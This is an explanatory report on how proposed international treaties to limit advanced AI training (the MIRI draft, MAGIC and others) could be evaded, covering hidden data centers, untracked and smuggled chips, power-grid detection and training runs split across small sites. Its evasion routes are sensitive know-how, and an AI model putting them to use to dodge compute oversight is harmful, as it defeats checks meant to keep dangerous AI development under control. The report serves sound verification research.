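# Security weaknesses of international regimes for controlling advanced AI

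## What the regimes would control and how they could fail

An international regime for controlling advanced AI is an agreement among states to restrict the development of the most capable AI systems and to check compliance. Designs fall into two broad kinds. In a verified-limit regime, states cap AI development or attach conditions to it, and give one another the means to check compliance. In a shared monopoly, only one multinational body may develop the most advanced AI. Neither kind exists as of December 2026.

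Researchers have nonetheless written several designs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, is a complete draft treaty of verified limits. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sketches a shared monopoly built around a single laboratory. Both groups of researchers worry most about AI systems that humans can no longer control, and want governments to act before anyone trains one. Both designs start with control of a physical object, the AI chip.

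### Training, inference and computing power

A modern AI model consists of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers produce the weights through training, in which a computer runs data through the model, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. They usually follow the main run with post-training, which shapes the model's behavior or gives it new skills. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write software, and does not change the weights.

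The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and one operation is one FLOP (a floating-point operation). The largest run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, is that of xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The group finds that training runs for leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Chip speed is a different quantity, operations per second. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, which manages about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and an H100-equivalent is that much capacity from any make of chip. (The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) rest on 8-bit speeds where a chip supports them, while Scher and colleagues use 16-bit speeds, so two counts of the same fleet can differ somewhat.)

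Training and inference run on the same chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and used roughly half for research and training and half for serving users. An inspector who has counted the chips in a building therefore knows how large a training run it could hold, but still has to establish what the chips are doing, which is called workload verification.

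### Why the proposals fasten on chips

AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms, a division that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also uses. Data and algorithms can be emailed across a border, but chips are physical. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, bases its approach on this difference, because a state can control hardware, and let others check those controls, much more easily than it can with data or algorithms.

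The quantities involved also make the chips easier to track. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the leading developers use hundreds of thousands of such chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) then owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, so a government that wanted to locate most of the chips could start by asking them.

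New AI chips depend on a few suppliers. Each chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data, and an advanced packaging process called CoWoS joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has about 90 percent of the world's advanced logic fabrication. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* records that TSMC also controls essentially all CoWoS capacity and that three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory. Further upstream, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point to the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the one to three manufacturers at many steps in the AI chain with the 6 to 59 worldwide for each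 dual-use product on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that export nuclear technology.

Some of these chokepoints are more useful to an inspector than others. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Much of the remaining logic goes into phones and other products. An inspector would therefore see mostly AI parts at a packaging line or memory plant, but would have to pick them out from many other chips at a logic factory. Scher and colleagues accordingly put memory production among the first places to monitor.

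Control over the existing supply chain would also be incomplete, because China is building its own. Buyers who see a control coming can stockpile before it takes effect. In the last quarter of 2024, the share of high-bandwidth memory that Epoch AI could not assign to the big four designers rose to about 38 percent, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling ahead of American export controls. A treaty under negotiation would give buyers plenty of notice.

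Belfield concedes that the case for controlling chips is conditional. It weakens if larger training runs stop producing better models, if better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, or if developers learn to train efficiently across scattered sites.

### Verified limits: the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues sort training runs by size. Parties may not conduct training runs above 10^24 FLOP or allow anyone in their territory to do so. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first report its code, its data and the planned size of the run, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without permission. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training of models that predate the agreement. Many of those models already exceed the new limit,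 and nobody can recall them because their weights are public. States can still try to prevent large improvements to them.

Limits on runs mean little without control of the hardware, so the draft also regulates chips. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must sit in a declared facility, a data center that the party has reported to the regime and opened to monitoring. Parties have 120 days to find these clusters, gather them and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers. They must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Monitors track new chips from the factory to installation, and a factory that they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Workload verification inside declared facilities uses inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared jobs. If these methods leave too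 much doubt, the operator must switch the chips off.

The figure of 16 is based on how long the chips would take to reach each threshold. Running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so the owner of an unregistered cluster that size could exceed it undetected fairly easily. Reaching the prohibited threshold of 10^24 FLOP would take two years. Very few private individuals own that many chips.

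Since better algorithms would let a smaller training run achieve more, the draft also restricts research on training methods for general-purpose systems, on decentralized training, and on more efficient AI chips. It leaves existing chips and models in use, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could therefore turn its chips to prohibited training at short notice. They estimate that if the world instead scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild.

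An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, governs the arrangement by consensus. It can order a challenge inspection of a suspect site, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. Because the council acts by consensus, either founding member could block an inspection of its own territory under the current draft. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allowed a majority of a 15-member council to approve an inspection. The later draft partly compensates by relying on American and Chinese intelligence services, which receive everything the technical staff learn and reach their own conclusions. Enforcement ranges from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centers.

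### A shared monopoly: MAGIC

Under the MAGIC proposal, the world's leading AI researchers would work in one highly secure facility, the only place where training advanced AI would be legal. Their mandate would be to build safe systems slowly, starting with models no more capable than existing ones and scaling up only after showing that those were safe. Hausenloy and colleagues would cut the facility's sensitive systems off from the internet, compartmentalize the scientists, vet their backgrounds and monitor how they live. They suggest a neutral host such as Singapore. All member states would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as medical discoveries, but only a select group would take part in the most sensitive research. Deciding who would control the laboratory is harder, and the proposal includes little about voting.

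A moratorium would apply everywhere else to training runs above a set size, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Members would oblige cloud-computing companies to refuse larger runs. They argue that this needs no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. That may be true of a start-up that rents its chips, but it offers little reassurance about a government or cloud company that trains on its own hardware. In the long run, the proposal would use the same tools as the MIRI draft: a directory of chips, mutual verification among members, and export controls against non-parties (states that have not joined) and members that break the rules. It does not set out detailed enforcement rules.

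A shared monopoly therefore needs a verified-limit regime around it and inherits that regime's weaknesses. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that agreements to pool AI resources could already be verified, since joint institutions normally let their members see how shared property is used. They judged that rules about what computations run in national data centers could not yet be verified, though they thought five years of serious effort could change that. MAGIC's members could probably monitor their joint laboratory well enough long before they could be sure what other laboratories were doing.

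### Where the proposals draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals and found numerical compute thresholds in four. These are the MIRI draft and three papers from 2025: *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The table also includes MAGIC. Some of the proposals also limit capacity, in FLOP per second, and the figures in brackets are those limits in H100-equivalents.

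| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | License or monitoring from (FLOP) | Ban on capacity above (FLOP per second) | License or monitoring of capacity from (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | 10^24 | lower tier, no figure | none | none |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | 10^24 | 10^22 | none | 1.6×10^16 (16) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | none |
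| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 (10,000) | 10^17 (100) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 (100,000) | 10^18 (1,000) |

The strict caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a wide enough span to amount to different policies. A ban at 10^24 would be a rollback, since OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, the figure Belfield uses. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025. They set the threshold low on purpose, because nobody knows what size of run becomes dangerous and because later algorithms will get more out of the same computing. A threshold of 10^27 is twice the size of Grok 4's run. If runs grow fivefold a year, developers will reach it in about five months, so such a cap would hold the frontier roughly where it is. Miotti, who co-wrote both MAGIC and *A Narrow Path*, moved from the lowest figure in the table to the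 highest in two years.

A low compute cap is safer if everyone obeys it, but it is also easier to break in secret. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in 12 days but would need about 32 years to reach 10^27. A regime enforcing the lower cap therefore has to find much smaller sites, which are hard to tell from ordinary commercial buildings.

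### Adversaries and failures

Five kinds of adversary could defeat these arrangements. The most capable is a member state, which can give orders to its companies, delay inspectors and use its intelligence services to hide violations. A non-party, meaning a state that has not joined, has accepted no obligations. Under the MIRI draft it loses legal access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, though it could still rent monitored chips in member countries. A company has its own chips and expertise and may deceive its government as well as the regime. An insider, such as a data-center engineer, a laboratory scientist or an inspector, already has access that others would have to steal. An outside attacker breaks in, over a network or in person, and may work for a criminal group or a state. One government can fill several of these roles. Scher and colleagues single out two threats to their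 own draft: countries that stay outside and secret state-backed projects inside member countries.

What these adversaries might do comes down to five failures: evasion, misuse of declared assets, attack, breakout and capture.

Evasion means doing prohibited work where the regime does not monitor. The adversary may use hidden capacity (chips outside declared facilities and unknown to the regime) or spread a run over many sites that each stay below the registration limit. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations in monitored facilities, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that already exist. Evasion defeats the last two. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first as thresholds fall.

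Misuse of declared assets occurs when the operator of a registered data center passes off prohibited training as inference or as a permitted training run. It defeats the first of those tasks. A company could attempt it alone, but would be much harder to catch with its government's help.

An attack here means theft, sabotage or seizure by force. Under verified limits, the targets are the declared facilities and the monitoring equipment inside them. Rivals know where these facilities are, which Scher and colleagues consider a benefit because consolidated chips are easier to disable if their owner cheats. In a shared monopoly, the main targets are the laboratory and the model weights it holds.

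Breakout is a party's open or sudden move from compliance to prohibited development, using assets it holds or can seize. The time from that move to the finished system is the breakout time, and existing data centers could make it short. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated how much the largest site of late 2025 could train in a month. Twenty runs of that size take about 4×10^26 FLOP, so the site could use up the MIRI draft's entire 10^24 allowance in under two hours and come close to Grok 4's total within the month. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the sooner a country that advances in secret reaches the frozen frontier and the less time the others have to respond. Under a shared monopoly, the host country could also break out by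 taking over the laboratory.

Capture happens when one member, a faction or the staff of a shared body takes control of it for their own ends. It mainly threatens the shared monopoly, because an inspectorate has no frontier model of its own. An inspectorate does have influence worth capturing. Under the MIRI draft, for example, its director can change the training thresholds for 30 days in an emergency. The other four failures threaten both kinds of regime. Someone who cheats on verified limits still has to train the forbidden system, while someone who captures or robs the shared laboratory may get a finished one.

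## Hidden data centers and untracked chips

Hidden capacity, the chips that a regime does not know about, is a different problem from the misuse of known chips. Inspectors who distrust a declared data center can walk through it, measure its power use and, as a last resort, order the operator to switch it off, but they can do none of this to a data center the regime does not know about.

Koopmanschap and Barten set out three enforcement tasks that follow this difference. Preventing escape concerns chips already in monitored facilities, preventing uncontrolled acquisition concerns newly made chips, and detecting hidden capacity concerns existing chips that their owners have not declared. They ask how well each task can still be carried out as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls.

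Preventing escape and preventing acquisition both have a crude fallback. If monitors cannot tell what a declared data center is doing, someone can cut the power to the whole building from one point. If they cannot follow new chips out of the factory, the few plants that make them can stop production. Both remedies are expensive, but they work about as well under a low threshold as under a high one. Detection has no such fallback, because nobody can switch off a cluster they have not found. A lower threshold also makes the search harder, because the sites become less distinctive and many more ordinary buildings resemble them. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first. Detection gets easier if control of new chips is complete, since the search then has to succeed only once, when a state joins.

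### What gives a data center away

AI chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so a large cluster needs a lot of cooling equipment as well as a large power supply. Searchers look for both. The table shows how these signs weaken as clusters get smaller, and how long each cluster would take to reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in the MIRI draft if it ran at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Chance of recognizing it from above | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
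|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 130 MW | very large tower or chiller arrays | high | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | good | 3 days |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | doubtful | 4 weeks |
| 100 | about 100 kW | ordinary air-conditioning units | very low | 10 months |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need 130 megawatts (MW), about as much power as 100,000 American homes use. Such a site needs transmission lines, and Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the lines serving aluminum smelters, which have similar power needs. An operator could bury the cables, but the digging would take a long time and would also be visible in satellite images.

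A data center with 10,000 H100s occupies only roughly 2,000 square meters, and its cooling becomes the best clue. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American survey data in which 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, against 3 percent of the rest, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. A cluster of 1,000 H100s uses air-cooled chillers instead, as do hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-meter container and uses a type of cooling unit found in 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

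The researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier that recognizes data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, in a small test, it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show the exact capacity below which recognition fails. Recognizing a data center in an image is also easier than searching a whole country for one.

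Civilian researchers have tried to search more widely for data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its team confirms sites mainly through satellite images, permits and company statements. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the team's catalog covered sites holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The share is low partly because the team looked only for the largest sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the team's warning that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing.

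Electricity records are a second, independent source, though Koopmanschap and Barten expect little from them alone. A utility can easily see a steady load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads of that size. The US government has identified 137 such mines. At 1 MW, large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses have similar loads, and at 100 kilowatts (kW), millions of sites do. Intercepted communications add little, because the heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

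The remaining ways to find a hidden data center rely on people and records. A data center needs electricians, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, and any of them might talk. It also needs many specialized parts besides chips, so suppliers' records can expose it. Scher and colleagues rate only four methods as very useful to foreign verifiers at every scale down to 16 chips: mandatory reporting (which a determined cheat would ignore), supply records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers. They expect whistleblowers to come forward because governments would sign such a treaty only when many people already feared AI. But smaller sites employ fewer people, and a state can choose staff it trusts to keep quiet.

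Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, as long as nobody is deliberately hiding them. They caution that this figure rests on a single open-source analysis. The analysis does not show that smaller sites are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may do better than published research. But if a state hides its work, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

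The MIRI draft makes a similar concession in its timetable. In its appendix on finding chips, clusters of more than 10,000 chips are expected to be found on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the rest are allowed two years. On this schedule, many of the smallest clusters the treaty covers would miss its 120-day registration deadline by more than a year.

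### What a missed cluster could train

Suppose that a search misses one site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and 40 percent is a reasonable utilization for a training run. Together the chips perform 4×10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1.3×10^26 FLOP in a year. That is more than 100 times the 10^24 FLOP cap, about six times the compute used to train GPT-4, and about a quarter of the compute used to train Grok 4.

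The same arithmetic gives the smallest hidden cluster that could reach a given cap within a year.

| Cap on a training run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in one year |
|---|---|
| 10^24 | about 80 |
| 10^25 | about 800 |
| 10^26 | about 8,000 |
| 10^27 | about 80,000 |

Under the strictest proposed cap, the smallest data center that searchers can reliably find is more than 100 times the size of the smallest one that matters. Under a cap of 10^27, the smallest data center that could break the rule within a year is about eight times larger than the detection limit. Existing search methods are therefore far too weak for the first cap but roughly adequate for the second, at least until a state starts deliberately hiding data centers.

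Dozens of existing models were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so a site that crosses that threshold has not necessarily built anything dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose the threshold to leave a safety margin. The margin would allow for an occasional small violation but not for a secret program that trains at 10^26 FLOP a year, and a 10,000-chip site is at the edge of what searchers can find. Better algorithms would shrink the margin further.

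### Searching the power grid

Electricity data may be more useful than Koopmanschap and Barten suppose. They assume that enough businesses run around the clock to hide a small cluster, but Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, found that few buildings draw power so steadily. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only 6 had an average load above 90 percent of their peak in a typical month. A cluster that trains day and night would be about that steady. The buildings were a convenience sample, but a nationally representative model of American buildings gave an even smaller share with such steady loads. Even 16 H100s would draw some 26 kW with their cooling, as much as 20 American homes.

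Utilities have found loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they did so at about 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the total of its customers' meter readings there and investigated where the two differed. It cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

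A more careful evader would connect the chips to the existing power supply of a large electricity customer. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, since otherwise the increase would be noticeable. He estimates that only about fifty American industrial sites could hide 20,000 H100s, and fewer than a thousand could hide 2,048. Inspectors who visited 329 of those sites at random each year would have a 95 percent chance of finding a single 2,048-chip cluster within two years. Parshall considers this manageable, since the US workplace-safety agency already makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

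Foreign inspectors would have far fewer visits, only 20 a year per country under the MIRI draft. Forty visits over two years, spread at random across the roughly 700 hosts that Parshall's figures imply, would have about a 6 percent chance of success. Real challenge inspections would do better than chance because they would follow up on intelligence, and domestic authorities could add many visits of their own. The two-year window is a harder problem, because at the speeds Parshall assumes, 2,048 H100s need only about a week to pass the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would most likely discover the violation long after it happened.

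The method also assumes that inspectors can trust the grid data. This assumption is reasonable when a government is looking for a rogue company, but a government hiding its own project from a rival could have its utilities alter the records. Foreign verifiers would need independent meters to detect the changes.

Power generated off the grid, which Parshall sets aside, would not appear in those records. xAI built its Colossus 1 data center in a few months with mobile gas turbines and at first ran it without a grid connection, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Critics told Axios that such sites could be slower to deploy, less reliable and more expensive than expanding the grid. A state that wanted secrecy might accept those drawbacks. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers already produce electricity in the low hundreds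 of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s.

### Under water, underground or in plain sight

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) warned that inspections and similar methods would struggle to find underwater data centers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) estimated that an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 steel pods. These are engineering estimates, since nobody has built anything close. Microsoft's best-known trial, Project Natick, put 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 and drew 240 kW.

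Supplying power and cooling is feasible. Existing submarine cables carry several times that much electricity, and cold seawater replaces the chillers that a site on land would need. Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Many common faults need a technician to reseat a connector or clean an optical fiber, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod on the seabed. A state could install many spares and route around the failures, but Teague and colleagues still expect severe delays. Less than 1 percent of Natick's servers failed, but this is only partly reassuring because its nitrogen atmosphere protects chips from corrosion and does little for optical links.

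Once built, the underwater cluster would be hard to detect. At the depth of today's underwater sites, about 35 meters, an ordinary coastal current would disperse the heat so that the surface warmed by less than its natural variation in temperature. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the electrical transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometers away, so they would usually need to be inside the suspect state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at the same frequencies.

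Construction is much more visible. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, the closest existing equivalent to the pods' pressure hulls, and they do so in a few large shipyards that satellites already monitor. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables. Most broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that stops broadcasting. This visibility helps only if someone is watching during construction. A state that laid its cable before the treaty, or passed it off as part of a wind farm, would leave little to find except the repair ships.

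Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would probably build on land. A mine or excavated cavern gives technicians easy access, and the digging can pass for civil engineering. An ordinary-looking industrial building is easier still, because equipment arrives in normal deliveries and staff drive to work. Such sites may be easier to detect once they are running, but building them doesn't require a fleet of special ships. The underwater case is therefore most useful as a warning against searching exotic places first.

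### Chips that nobody has traced

Verifiers can count chips instead of looking for buildings. They subtract the chips with known owners from the total produced and treat the remainder as an upper limit on hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's data, which covers 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million comprise 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million belonging to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Investigators who know a chip's owner may still not know where it is.

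Smuggling accounts for some of the remainder. Scher and colleagues think it likely that smugglers had brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China by 2025, despite US export controls. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that need authorization over a mobile network, collects recent cases. In one, US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business in October 2026. They allege that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore under false paperwork. That sum would buy nearly 10,000 H100s at 2025 prices. The comparison is loose because the shipments included older and consumer chips, but this single alleged operation handled roughly as much money as the hidden cluster in the worked example would cost. Investigators in such cases pieced the route together from shipping and payment records months or years later.

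Smugglers have also allegedly deceived inspectors. In December 2026 the US Justice Department extended an existing case to a Chinese electronics executive. Prosecutors allege that he worked on behalf of the company Megaspeed, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) adds that the alleged scheme used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had left for China. If the allegation is true, a treaty inspector could not rely on counting servers and would also have to check serial numbers against factory records and test that the chips can compute.

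Export controls are an imperfect guide to how a treaty would work. They restrict sales but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes, provide no means of their own to detect diversion through third countries. China also has no duty to help enforce American law, whereas a party to the MIRI draft would have to search its own territory and admit foreign monitors. Smuggling should be harder under those conditions, but when the treaty began, the chips already smuggled would still be in the hands of people practiced at concealing them.

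Chips that report their location would be harder to hide. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites location-checking technology built by Nvidia and a Chip Security Act that a US House committee passed in March 2026. Scher and colleagues want to add tracking to existing chips through firmware updates, but they admit that owners can decline the update and that a capable state could probably defeat the tracking. It would mostly catch private owners.

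China's own chip production also weakens the count, because foreign verifiers can learn less from Nvidia's sales records as more of China's chips come from Chinese factories. Deng reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026) that the two Chinese chip designers are set to dominate the country's market for AI server chips. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect domestic designs to displace nearly all of Nvidia's and AMD's sales there. Ma reported in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, that Huawei has brought its next Ascend processor forward by three quarters, to early 2027.

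High-bandwidth memory should limit how many chips Huawei can build, since three foreign companies dominate its production. No Chinese maker yet produces it in volume, but Huawei is shipping its own. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that the source of this memory is unnamed. It could be old stock or an undisclosed supplier. Until verifiers know which, they cannot use the three companies' deliveries to calculate Huawei's chip output.

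Untracked chips could come from China's known factories, because the regime would have to rely on China's own production records to count the chips made before monitors arrived. This would not require a secret factory, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider infeasible for frontier chips today because such plants are too large and complex to hide.

### How many chips would escape

A member of MIRI's technical governance team has offered a personal guess that, with the draft agreement in force, monitors would find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones, but miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. The width of that range is probably the most informative thing about the guess. If one project controlled all the missing chips, it could perform 1.3×10^26 FLOP a year at the low end, as in the worked example, and about 6×10^27 at the high end, enough for a dozen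 runs the size of Grok 4's every year.

MIRI replies that the missing chips would matter less over time, because chips wear out and nobody could replace them if monitors tracked all new production. Whistleblowers, supplier audits and inspections would keep exposing hidden sites, and the threat of sanctions or even the destruction of AI infrastructure would discourage people from building them. A secret project would also need researchers. MIRI believes that only some hundreds of people are critical to frontier work, few enough for auditors to track, though it accepts that this safeguard weakens as AI systems take over more of the research.

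Chip wear is the weakest part of the reply. MIRI knows of no good estimate of how fast chips fail, and they wear out slowly compared with the time training takes. Even if a third of the chips in a 10,000-chip cluster failed each year, the rest would still complete about 10^26 FLOP in the first year. Attrition helps against a project that starts late or runs for many years, which matters for a treaty meant to last decades, but it does very little against one that is ready on the treaty's first day.

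The argument from scattered ownership is stronger. Half a million missing chips would start out spread among smugglers, small companies, universities and perhaps a ministry or two. Somebody would have to buy them up, move them and power them, or link them where they are. Each purchase exposes the buyer to informants and to police posing as sellers, one of the few methods that Scher and colleagues expect to work on the smallest clusters. A state that set its chips aside before signing would not need to make those purchases, and its own police would not be looking for the chips.

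## Training runs split across many small sites

Several sites can train one model together over the internet while each stays small enough to avoid registration. Under the MIRI draft, anyone may keep sixteen H100s in an office without registering them. Linking two such offices in different towns for one large training run can break the cap, even though neither site looks unusual. Finding one of the sites is therefore not enough to establish a violation. The regime must also work out which sites belong to the same run and add up their computation.

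Compute structuring means dividing a training run so that no single part triggers the rules. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare it to bank customers splitting a large sum of cash into deposits that each fall below the limit for reporting. A developer might run the parts one after another, passing on the partly trained weights, or run them all at once at different sites. Running them at once used to be impractical over ordinary connections because the sites had to exchange too much data. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that newer methods make it far more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

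Training across many sites can be distributed or decentralized, and people often confuse the two. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across distant sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in several data centers, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. In decentralized training, a community contributes the chips and in principle no central body is in charge, although as of mid-2025 no project had completely removed central coordination. Both use the same techniques, but a government or company that wanted to break a treaty secretly would choose distributed training. A decentralized project that recruits openly is easy to find, but it may have no operator whom a government could order to stop.

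### How distant sites train one model

In an ordinary data center, each chip processes part of a batch of data, and the chips combine their corrections to the weights before starting the next batch. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way would take 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps).

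Low-communication training reduces traffic between sites in two ways. First, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then sends out the change in its weights since the last exchange. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the shared model and start the next round from the same weights. DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, allows up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Second, the sites compress what they send. Each site sends only the largest changes, in low precision, and carries the remainder over to the next round so that little information is permanently lost.

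*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published run of this kind, which used both savings. Anyone with suitable machines could join, and the participants trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). They exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold, which cut the data sent more than 4,000-fold compared with exchanging full updates at every step. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. The Covenant model did somewhat worse than Llama on several tests of common sense. The two models had different training data, so the comparison is rough, but training on scattered machines clearly did not ruin the result.

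Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, half the MIRI draft's cap. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s, which made the sites slightly too large to escape registration. Runs split across smaller sites have still exceeded 10^22 FLOP, the level above which the draft requires permission. INTELLECT-1, a 2024 run by the start-up Prime Intellect, used at most 112 H100s at 14 sites, eight per site, and reached about 6×10^22 FLOP. *Agora* (2026) describes a public run in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics chips, reached about 2.6×10^22 FLOP in 40 days. The run was 63 percent as efficient as a centralized H100 cluster and continued even though machines dropped out 607 times.

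### What splitting a run would cost

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, tested the 16-chip line in the MIRI draft, which his own institute had published. He imagined a well-funded developer who keeps every site below the line, connects the sites at 100 Mbps and trains for up to about two years. His model estimates how much well-organized training in one place would produce an equally good system:

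effective compute = operations performed × efficiency factor × proportion penalty

The efficiency factor accounts for the compute lost by scattering the chips. Training for longer between exchanges wastes 2 to 10 percent of the compute, and compressing the updates wastes about 1 percent. If the model is too big for one site, splitting it between sites adds another loss. Most of the waste usually comes from averaging many copies of the model. Each copy learns from different data and may find a different way to reduce its errors, and the average of two good solutions can be worse than either. Rahman estimates that averaging alone leaves between 15 and 90 percent of the compute usable.

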